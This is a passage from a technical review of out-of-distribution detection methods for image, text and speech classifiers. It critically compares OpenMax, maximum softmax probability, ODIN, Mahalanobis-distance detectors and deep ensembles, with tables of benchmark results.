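OpenMax also has several settings to choose. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made it better at rejecting unfamiliar images, but also made it reject too many familiar ones. Bendale and Boult recommended choosing the settings by trial on training images and a sample of unknown ones. They said this was only a rough calibration, because nobody can tune a system on "unknown unknowns".

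They left adversarial images out of the test for a similar reason. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead altered so that the network labeled it "scuba diver", because the two classes have very different patterns. It would probably accept a hammerhead altered to be labeled "great white shark". The score would therefore have depended on which pairs of classes they chose, and they knew of no meaningful way to choose them.

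### Confidence as a ranking

Eleven months after OpenMax appeared, Hendrycks and Gimpel posted the first version of their paper, which used a much simpler detector, the maximum softmax probability. Bendale and Boult had used the same score as their baseline. It requires no curve fitting, its only setting is the threshold, and the classifier already computes it.

Its MNIST network labeled random noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%, yet the confidence scores still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the network was even more confident about real digits. For example, a confidence threshold of 99.5% could reject 90% of the noise images and keep 90% of the digits, even if the average confidence on noise were 91%.

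So the confidence is wrong as a probability but useful for ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same with ordinary mistakes. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% in its wrong answers, but when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence 93% of the time. They concluded that estimating a model's confidence was "not as bleak as previously believed". However, the right threshold may be extremely close to 1, so even a threshold of 0.9 would probably accept much of the noise.

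For images, they tested three networks on noise and on pictures from other datasets, including SUN (photographs of scenes), Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), and notMNIST (characters in printed typefaces).

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence in them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
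| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 87% | 95% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 92% | 85% |

On MNIST, the AUROC falls steadily as the network's average confidence in the unfamiliar images rises, as expected, since they are always compared with the same digits. The CIFAR-10 network, however, was more confident on average about noise than about scenes, but the detector still separated noise slightly better. Confidence probably varies more among scenes, so that a few get as much as a real CIFAR-10 image even though most get less.

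Average confidence is an even worse guide when comparing networks. The CIFAR-100 network's average confidence on scenes was only 56%, much lower than the CIFAR-10 network's, but its AUROC was also lower. With 100 classes, its confidence was often low on its own test images too.

These figures also depend heavily on the particular network. In the first version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98% on noise, and the AUROC was 84%. For the later version, they trained a wider network for 50 passes through the data instead of 31. Average confidence fell to 77% and the AUROC rose to 97%, although test error only fell from 5.77% to 4.96%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for scenes rose from 80% to 91%, while test error fell from 25.1% to 20.7%.

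Both versions used the same score, so changes in the network alone moved the result by as much as 13 points. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that every AUROC differed from chance with high statistical significance. This shows that the detector worked on those networks, but not that another training run would give a similar AUROC.

They also seem to have made the test somewhat easier by leaving out images that the network misclassified. The paper describes the in-distribution group in one place as all test images and in another as only the correctly classified ones. The figures fit the second description. A random detector's AUPR equals the share of positive inputs, and for noise the paper reports this as 49% with CIFAR-10 but 43% with CIFAR-100, although both test sets have 10,000 images. Removing misclassified images, which make up a fifth of the CIFAR-100 test set, helps the detector because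 they tend to have low confidence.

This exclusion is defensible, since Jaeger and colleagues later recommended it for tests on new classes. But in deployment there is no way to know which familiar images the classifier has misclassified, and the detector would reject many of them along with the scenes.

### Text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel repeated the tests on text and speech, which few later papers on image detectors did, and got the weakest results on text.

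| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence in them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 47% | 95% |
| 6 news subjects | 2 other news subjects | 72% | 92% |
| 15 online newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
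| English speech | The same speech with background noise | 52% to 60% | 98% to 100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

For newsgroups and news subjects, they split one dataset by holding back some of its classes, as open set researchers usually do. The AUROC of 75% on newsgroups probably reflects how similar some of the classes are. For example, the collection has separate groups for PC and Macintosh hardware. High confidence is reasonable when a classifier trained on one of these receives a message from the other, as it was for AlexNet with the subway train.

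The weblog result, at 61%, is not much better than guessing. The network labeled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, so the detector had to decide for each word whether it came from a newspaper or a blog. Hendrycks and Gimpel explained that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and marked these examples as "atypically close to the training distribution". A familiar word such as "the" is the same part of speech in both newspapers and blogs, so the network can label it correctly with high confidence.

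It is therefore debatable whether the weblog result counts against the detector. As a test of recognizing where a word came from, it is close to a failure. A user who only wanted to know when the labels were wrong might not mind, because confidence was good at that: on *Wall Street Journal* text it separated correct labels from mistakes with an AUROC of 96%. (The paper gives no such figure for weblogs.)

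In the speech test, the network divided a recording into short frames and predicted a speech sound for each, with an extra "blank" symbol for frames where no new sound began. It predicted blank with high confidence for most frames, whether or not the recording was familiar, so its unadjusted confidence was not useful for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the blank's logit before applying softmax, so that the remaining probabilities showed how strongly the network favored one sound over the others.

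With that change, the detector flagged speech with added noise almost perfectly. The noise, from places such as airports and trains, more than doubled the network's transcription errors. Chinese speech was harder to detect, perhaps because many of its sounds are so similar to English ones that the network still gave one answer a high probability.

In all these tests, the detector measured the network's confidence in its top class. Unfamiliar inputs often lower that confidence, but an input that strongly resembles one known class gets high confidence for the same reason that a real member does. Chow's rule has the same limitation, and maximum softmax probability is in effect Chow's rule applied to inputs that the rule assumes will never occur. Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments showed that the method still works fairly often, but their paper has no theory of when it should work.

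### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a second detector, the "abnormality module", to show that other researchers could do better. It has three parts, trained in two stages:

1. They trained a classifier together with a decoder, a set of extra layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal values. At this stage they used only ordinary training data.
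2. They froze those layers and added new ones, which use the squared difference between each part of the input and its reconstruction.
3. They trained the new layers to tell ordinary training examples from deliberately distorted ones. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that scores how normal the input is.

For speech, the distorted training examples contained white, pink or brown noise, which are simple artificial hisses and rumbles. The test recordings contained real background noise, so the module had to detect kinds of distortion it had not been trained on. The speech classifier was a simpler network that predicted the sound in the middle of an 11-frame window.

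| Test speech | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, abnormality module |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant noise | 68% | 95% |
| Car noise | 70% | 98% |
| Airport noise | 75% | 100% |
| Background chatter | 94% | 100% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average of all nine tests | 80% | 97% |

Maximum softmax probability did much worse here than on the earlier speech network, although the noises were the same. Noise hardly affected this network's answers. It misclassified 29.69% of frames in the clean recordings and 30.43% in the noisy ones, and its confidence changed too little to be useful for detecting the noise. The module instead measured how well the decoder could reconstruct the sound, which noise does affect.

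Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that it may be important in practice to detect unfamiliar inputs even when they do not greatly confuse the network. That seems right for a safety monitor, which might need to detect a faulty microphone before the errors start. But for someone who just wants a transcript, the detector with the much better AUROC in this experiment could easily be the less useful one. The network was nearly as accurate on noisy speech as on clean speech, so rejecting all the noisy recordings would discard almost as many correct answers as rejecting clean ones.

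On MNIST, the module raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%. It was trained on digits that had been blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise was also one of the five test sets, so its score on that set is less impressive than its perfect scores on Omniglot and notMNIST.

Pomerleau had used reconstruction in much the same way for a self-driving van in 1992, and Bromley and Denker had trained a digit reader on deliberately unsuitable images in 1993. Hendrycks and Gimpel's module combined the two ideas and had the limits of both. Their paper reports no results for it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They wrote that it outperformed the baseline on "some (but not all) tasks", but every comparison in the paper shows a gain, so they presumably left out the failures.

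### A baseline for others to beat

The most influential contribution of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper was not either detector but the effort to give detection shared tests and scores to beat, which image classification already had. They listed "the designation of standard tasks and evaluation metrics" among their contributions, released their code, and said they hoped other researchers would surpass their results.

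Hendrycks and Gimpel built the tasks by pairing existing datasets. This took little work, but it introduced flaws that the datasets' makers had no reason to worry about. They also offered a grading scale for AUROC in a footnote, from "excellent" above 90% to "fail" below 60%, which they called debatable and imprecise.

Maximum softmax probability was also an easy baseline to compare against. To compare a new method with OpenMax, a researcher would have to compute class averages, fit the curves and choose several settings, and could be accused of choosing them badly. Maximum softmax probability takes one line of code and has no such settings. It wasn't always the best simple score, though. In the first version of the paper that proposed it, a score based on how far the full set of probabilities was from an even split reached an AUROC of 93% for CIFAR-100 against noise, compared with 84% for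 the maximum alone.

Their advice to later researchers was more careful than ordinary benchmark practice. They recommended testing on text as well as images, because a method that works on images may not work elsewhere. They also asked for the classifier's accuracy alongside the detection results, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for detecting errors. Finally, they advised researchers to run maximum softmax probability on their own classifiers and compare new methods with that, rather than with the exact numbers in the paper. This was good advice, given how much those numbers had changed between versions.

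Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested several directions for new methods. One was to flag an input that lies unusually far from other examples of its predicted class, which is close to what OpenMax already did. The detector ODIN appeared in 2017, and its paper compared it with maximum softmax probability, the kind of competition they had asked for.

### How new the problem was in 2016

Looking back on this work in the dissertation *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) recalled that in 2016 there was "not much work" on anomaly detection with deep networks. Density models, which estimate p(x), detected anomalies at close to chance level, and progress on detection was disconnected from mainstream progress on ImageNet and CIFAR. By this account, the paper was an attempt to revive the area, and reusing classification datasets let detection researchers draw on what the field already knew about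 those datasets.

Hendrycks wrote this account six years later, and his reputation rested partly on having changed the situation he describes. Other papers support some of it. Nguyen and colleagues had written in 2014 that density models could not yet handle images as large as ImageNet's, and Bendale and Boult had described open set recognition with deep networks as an unsolved problem. But Hendrycks also says the 2016 paper showed that a classifier's confidence "outperformed p(x) models" at detecting anomalies. This claim goes further than the paper, which has no density model in any of its comparisons.

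The claim that detection was cut off from ImageNet also needs a qualification, because Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet's own categories, using one of the most popular networks of the time. They published the results at a major conference four months before Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their paper, which included no ImageNet tests.

They also did not cite OpenMax in either version of the paper, although Bendale and Boult had already thresholded softmax probabilities on unfamiliar images and called the result a "relatively weak tool". Together, the papers show that the same score can look weak or surprisingly effective depending on the test. Fooling images and discarded ImageNet categories are much harder for it than scenes and noise. The two papers' results can't be compared directly, since one reports F-measures and the other AUROC and AUPR.

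The reference list also omits Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection, Chow, Smyth and the open set work of 2013, though it includes research on confidence in speech recognition from as far back as 1997. Bendale and Boult cited the open set papers, several of which were their own, but not Chow, Bishop or Smyth. "Underexplored" was a fair description of detection in deep networks, where two groups had started work within a year of each other. Neither paper pointed out that the description did not fit the problem in general.

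There is no sign that anyone left these papers out on purpose. The older work used other terms, such as "novelty" and "reject option", and appeared in engineering journals or conference volumes from before deep learning. But the survey by Salehi and colleagues, which Hendrycks helped to write, describes OpenMax as "concurrent" with Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. The two projects may have overlapped, but OpenMax was public eleven months earlier.

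The same survey credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with having "coined" the name "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so the claim needs checking against earlier papers, which partly support it. The adjective "out-of-distribution" is certainly older, since Bengio (2011) used it in the title *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*. That paper used altered characters and characters from other classes as extra training data, not as inputs to detect.

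In the October 2016 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" in passing, but defined the task as "abnormality and normality detection". They renamed it "in- and out-of-distribution detection" in the version for the 2017 ICLR conference. Someone else may have used the phrase earlier, but researchers now commonly cite this paper when they introduce the task.

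## Detectors added to a finished classifier: ODIN and Mahalanobis distance

In June 2017, eight months after Hendrycks and Gimpel invited other researchers to beat maximum softmax probability, Liang and colleagues posted a detector that did so by a wide margin. They called it ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", and presented it at ICLR in 2018. ODIN is post-hoc, which means anyone can add it to a trained classifier without retraining. The classifier still labels the original image, so adding ODIN doesn't change its predictions.

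### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN works in five steps:

1. Run the image x through the network and divide each of the N logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The probability of class i becomes S_i(x; T) = e^(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x)/T), where f_i(x) is the logit of class i.
2. Take the class ŷ with the highest probability, and compute the gradient of log S_ŷ(x; T). The gradient gives the rate at which the log score changes with each pixel value.
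3. Nudge every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)).
4. Run the nudged image x̃ through the network and compute its highest probability at the same temperature.
5. Accept the image as in-distribution if that probability is above a threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The nudge reverses a well-known adversarial attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. The largest nudge that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004, which is about one brightness level in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

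### Why a high temperature changes the ranking

Liang and colleagues usually set T to 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. The small differences that remain are still enough to rank images. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(f_ŷ/T) gives

S_ŷ = 1 / Σ_i e^(−(f_ŷ − f_i)/T).

When T is large, each exponential is close to 1 − (f_ŷ − f_i)/T. Substituting this and keeping only the first-order term gives

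S_ŷ ≈ 1/N + (f_ŷ − f̄) / (N·T),

where f̄ is the average of all N logits. Since N and T are the same for every image, the ranking depends only on the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

At the usual temperature of 1, the softmax score depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the next-highest ones, because the exponentials of much lower logits are negligible.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Score at T = 1 | Top logit minus average | Score at T = 1,000 |
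|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10, 7, −5 | 0.953 | 6 | 0.3353 |
| Unfamiliar object | 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 3 | 0.3343 |

At T = 1, the unfamiliar object ranks higher because the dog's resemblance to a cat lowers the dog's score, but at T = 1,000 the dog ranks higher because it is so unlike a truck. Liang and colleagues showed a similar pair of images classified by a network trained on CIFAR-10. The dog's "cat" logit was close behind its "dog" logit, and its "truck" logit was far lower. The unfamiliar image had one high logit, with the rest bunched together. They suggested this happens because some known classes share features and others don't.

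Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference, as the approximation implies. Temperature can't change how a two-class classifier ranks inputs, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits at any given temperature, so the cat-dog classifier would gain nothing from temperature scaling.

### Why the nudge helps

Every pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, so the small effects add up. To a first approximation,

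log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · Σ_p |∂ log S / ∂x_p|,

where the sum runs over all the pixel values. An image therefore gains in proportion to how sensitive its score is to its pixels.

At a high temperature, this amounts to widening the gap between the top logit and the average logit. Suppose images of a dog and an unfamiliar object both have a gap of 5, and the gap's sensitivities to the individual pixels add up to 2,000 for the dog and 1,000 for the object. Nudging every pixel by 0.0014 widens the dog's gap by 2.8 and the object's by 1.4, so the dog now has the larger gap.

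Liang and colleagues measured these sensitivities and found that they tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images, even among images with the same score. This explains why the nudge worked in their experiments, but they did not prove that familiar images must be more sensitive. Familiar images may be more sensitive because the network has learned to respond to details of real dogs, for example, so small changes to a picture of a dog can strengthen many of those details at once. Very large nudges made detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation no longer held.

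### What ODIN achieved

The main experiments used two network designs, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. Many of the OOD images came from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Liang and colleagues either cropped a small patch from each picture or shrank the whole picture to CIFAR size.

| Network | Trained on | OOD images | FPR95, maximum softmax probability | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, ODIN |
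|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 79.2% | 55.9% | 72.2% | 84.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
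| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.7% |

The paper's abstract quotes the first row, but the second row shows that the result depends heavily on the network. The Wide ResNet was the better classifier, with a test error of 3.71% against the DenseNet's 4.81%, but even with ODIN it accepted more than five times as many of the cropped images.

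ODIN helped least when the OOD images were similar in style to the training images, as in the last two rows. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. A red pepper from a held-out class produced nearly the same logits as an apple, so reweighting the logits could not separate the two. The best settings they found for this test were a temperature of 1 and a nudge of 0.0002, which make ODIN almost the same as maximum softmax probability.

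ODIN lowered FPR95 for every network and pair of datasets in the paper's main results, but other measures did not always improve, although the paper says that performance improved in every case. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on resized TinyImageNet, FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, but AUPR with CIFAR-10 as the positive class fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. On two sets of scene photographs, AUPR fell from 91.7% to 91.2% on one and stayed at 93.8% on the other. AUPR gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, so ODIN probably gave some OOD images very high scores while pushing many others below the threshold. A user worried mainly about the unfamiliar images that a detector accepts most confidently would have gained little.

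### The tuning procedure

ODIN has two settings besides the threshold, and Liang and colleagues chose them using OOD images. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 nudge sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images from the same dataset. Maximum softmax probability was not tuned on OOD images, and a real user wouldn't have a sample of the unfamiliar images in advance.

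They defended this procedure in an appendix, where they tuned ODIN on one dataset and tested it on others. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% whether they tuned on that dataset or on Gaussian noise. It rose to 14.9% when they tuned on cropped scene photographs, still far below the 40.7% for maximum softmax probability. With the Wide ResNet, FPR95 ranged from 25.5% to 32.9%, compared with 45.6% for maximum softmax probability. They concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant".

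This is a reasonable defense of the CIFAR-10 results, since ODIN beat the baseline in every combination. But a doubling of the error rate still matters, and the appendix has no such test for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the best nudge sizes were usually larger. A year later, a rival group tuned ODIN differently and got much worse results.

### Measuring distance in feature space

That group was Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), whose *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* proposed a detector that doesn't use softmax at all. It uses the network's features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the logits. Their detector averages the features of the training images in each class c to get a mean, μ_c. It also computes a single covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which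 ones vary together. The score of an image with features f(x) is

M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The expression after "min" is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to the class mean. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a cat-dog classifier has two features. Dogs average (4, 0) and cats average (−4, 0). In both classes, the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

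| Image | Features | Softmax confidence in "dog" | Ordinary distance to the dog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual dog | (1, 0.5) | 0.88 | 3.04 | 3.25 |
| Airplane | (4, 2.5) | 0.9997 | 2.5 | 25 |

The airplane is five standard deviations from the dog mean on the second feature. The softmax score doesn't depend on that feature because it doesn't help tell dogs from cats. Ordinary distance includes the feature but doesn't adjust for how little it normally varies. Both measures therefore rank the airplane as more familiar than the unusual dog, while the Mahalanobis distance ranks it as much less familiar.

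OpenMax also measured distances from class averages, but it used logits and did not adjust for how they vary together. Lee and colleagues did not cite it. Their method is closer to Bishop's 1994 proposal to distrust a network where the input density is low, except that it models the density of learned features instead of raw inputs.

### The argument for Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues justified the method with a result from classical statistics. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all classes share the same covariance, then Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The squared term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels. Chow's rule likewise loses information about how unusual an input is, which the Mahalanobis score keeps.

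The result shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't follow, and Lee and colleagues claimed only that a softmax classifier's features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they labeled each test image with the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance, and found this about as accurate as softmax. The class means were evidently well separated, but they could also be well separated if the features weren't Gaussian.

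A practical reason to share one covariance matrix among the classes is that each class usually has too few examples to estimate its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. A network with 512 features, like the ResNet in Lee's experiments, needs a matrix with more than 131,000 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix computed from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined.

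### Nudges, layers and the reviewers' questions

The full detector adds two steps. Like ODIN, it first changes the image slightly, in this case to move it toward the nearest class mean. It then takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, because earlier layers often separated the OOD images better than the last one. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by training a logistic regression to separate familiar images from a sample of the OOD images.

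They tested each addition with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD images.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With the nudge | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Mahalanobis distance alone did better than maximum softmax probability but much worse than ODIN. The detector beat ODIN only with at least one of the additions, and Lee and colleagues tuned both additions on 1,000 images from the OOD dataset.

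NIPS (2018) published the three reviews of *A Simple Unified Framework*, and two of the reviewers anticipated much of the later criticism. The first saw no evidence that the features were Gaussian, especially in the earlier layers, and asked why every class should have the same covariance. The reviewer also wrote that testing a detector on a kind of image it has already seen is "just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The second reviewer called the results "surprisingly good" and asked whether they came from the distance, the choice of features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. After reading the reply, both still wanted more controlled experiments. The third reviewer was satisfied, but doubted that the results on adversarial images would hold up for long.

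Lee and colleagues had partly addressed the second complaint by also tuning both detectors on adversarial versions of the training images instead of OOD images. The effect was largest for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. All figures below are FPR95.

| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
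|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 79.7% | 37.3% | 8.1% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 79.6% | 50.8% | 9.1% | 66.5% | 29.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 81.2% | 54.4% | 9.1% | 68.4% | 43.4% |

On house numbers, ODIN tuned on adversarial images did worse than the baseline it was meant to improve. Adversarial images are unusual tuning data, and Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the result shows that the choice of tuning images can greatly affect performance. Their own detector's FPR95 also rose from 8.1% to 58.1% when the tuning images changed.

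They wrote that their detector, even when tuned on adversarial images, beat ODIN tuned on real OOD images. By FPR95, this was true for 15 of the 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. All three exceptions were tests on house numbers.

### Results on a common benchmark

Both detectors did much worse when tested under the same conditions as many other methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 40 methods, tuning them on images from classes that did not appear in the test. Yixuan Li, who had helped create ODIN, was a coauthor. The benchmark separates "near" OOD images, which are hard to tell from the training data, from "far" ones, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is near and house numbers are far. The table shows AUROC for each group.

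| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% / 73.9% | 46.3% / 66.0% | 49.7% / 67.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 77.0% / 86.4% |

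ODIN did worse than maximum softmax probability on near images in all three cases, but better on far images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This roughly fits the results in the ODIN paper, where the method barely helped to separate the two CIFAR datasets. A simpler score, the top logit, did about as well as ODIN on far ImageNet images, at 89.6%. That isn't surprising, because ODIN's score at a high temperature is close to the top logit minus the average logit. Using the top logit doesn't require changing the input or running the network a second time.

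The Mahalanobis detector did even worse. Its multi-layer version, which had performed very well in 2018, was close to chance on near images for ImageNet and slightly worse than chance on those for CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues had tested it on the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN files released by Liang's group. Zhang and colleagues left those files out because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Early layers respond to fine textures, so the detector may have been picking up the resizing rather than the unfamiliar objects. The networks and tuning data also changed between the two studies, so the artifacts may not account for the whole drop.

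Using several layers may still help, however. *TrustMix* (2026), a paper on how models cope with distribution shift, reports that averaging Mahalanobis distances over intermediate layers gave a better signal in deeper networks than using the last layer alone. A plain average has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit to a sample of OOD images as Lee's logistic regression could.

The last row of the table shows relative Mahalanobis distance, a revision that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training images, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian's mean from the distance to the nearest class mean. If an image is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, both distances increase and the difference changes less. On near images for CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC from 58.7% to 80.2%, about the same as the score for maximum softmax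 probability.

### Repairing the Gaussian assumption

Seven years after the reviewer's question, Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested whether features are Gaussian and found that in many networks they are not. If 1,024 features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) would be nearly constant within each class. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied much more than that, both within classes and between them.

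This variation distorted the score because images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted them. A plain black image, for example, often has a short feature vector because it contains almost nothing for the network to respond to, so the detector could accept it.

Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length, keeping only its direction, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. For SwinV2, this reduced FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of photographs that people had checked to exclude the ImageNet classes. It also reduced the number of failed tests on simple synthetic images from 10 of 17 to none, where failing a test meant accepting at least 10% of its images.

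Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. Their correction lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for maximum softmax probability. It improved results for 41 of the networks. Two of the three exceptions already had feature vectors of nearly constant length, so there was little to correct. This supports their explanation better than the average improvement does, because it shows that the correction helped where feature lengths varied.

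The choice of network still mattered more than the correction. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the corrected detector had an average FPR95 of 72.9% on a small ResNet and 18.6% on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The transformer had first been trained on a much larger collection of ImageNet categories, which probably included some of the objects that the test treated as unfamiliar.

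Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that this dependence on the network is predictable. They used eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's features cluster by class to predict a short list of suitable detectors, without any OOD images. On a type of network they had not used to fit the predictions, the best detector on the list came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single detector did. But they used the test results to pick the best detector from each list, and a user would have to choose without those results.

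### What distance can't recover

A Mahalanobis detector can mistake unusual data for in-distribution data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested one on altered recordings of brain activity. The detector beat the other classifier-based methods at detecting recordings with shuffled channels or a changed sampling rate, but it did worse than random guessing on recordings that had passed through a high-pass filter. This filter removes slow waves, and the detector may have failed because the weaker signal produced short feature vectors, as black images do.

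Photographs of similar objects remain difficult even for the revised versions. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) took its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, so they came from the same source as the familiar ones. Of 21 post-hoc detectors, a member of the Mahalanobis family was the best on six of eight networks, always with the feature vectors scaled to equal length. But its lead was small, at 2.8 percentage points on the strongest network, and even the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images (FPR95).

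Researchers continue to revise the score. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, also uses how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. But all these methods depend on features that the network learned for classification. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a limit for distance-based scores. If neither familiar nor unfamiliar images vary much outside the few directions that separate the known classes, Mahalanobis distance can't use those other directions to tell them apart. In the two-feature example, the detector caught the airplane only because the network had a second feature, which played no part in separating cats from dogs. If training had reduced that feature to almost zero for every image, the airplane would have landed at about (4, 0), like a typical dog.

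## Detectors that need extra training: ensembles, density models and outlier data

Post-hoc detectors can use only what a classifier learned for its own task, so several groups between 2015 and 2018 added extra training. Some trained additional networks or a separate model of the inputs, and others included images from outside the classifier's classes in its training.

### Networks that disagree

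Two networks can classify cats and dogs equally well and still give opposite answers for an airplane. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used such differences as a warning. Their method trains M networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the images in its own random order. For a new image, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities:

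p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x).

They also tried training each network on its own random sample of the data, as people often do with decision trees. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and the results got worse. Different starting weights and a different order of training data were enough to make the networks differ.

To score an image, they computed the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ_k p(k|x) log p(k|x). Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if the classes share it equally. The table shows how this could work for five networks that classify images as cats or dogs.

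| Image | Probability of "dog" from each network | Average | Entropy of the average | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 0.99 from all five | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Shaggy pet | 0.59 from all five | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0 |
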